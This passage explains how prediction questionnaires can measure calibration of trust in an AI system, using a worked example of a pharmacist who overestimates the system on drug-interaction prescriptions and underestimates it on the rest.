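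A questionnaire could come closer to measuring calibration by asking for predictions. Suppose a pharmacist predicts how many of her next 100 prescriptions an AI system will get right, and she answers 14 of the 20 that involve drug interactions and 56 of the other 80. If the system gets 6 of the interaction cases and 64 of the others right, her total of 70 is correct, but she has overestimated the system on interactions and underestimated it on the rest. A single rating of trust would hide both errors. Her employer could repeat the questions every few months and compare her answers with the system's results and with the advice she accepted. To learn what the explanations contributed, the employer would also have to give them to some pharmacists and not to others.
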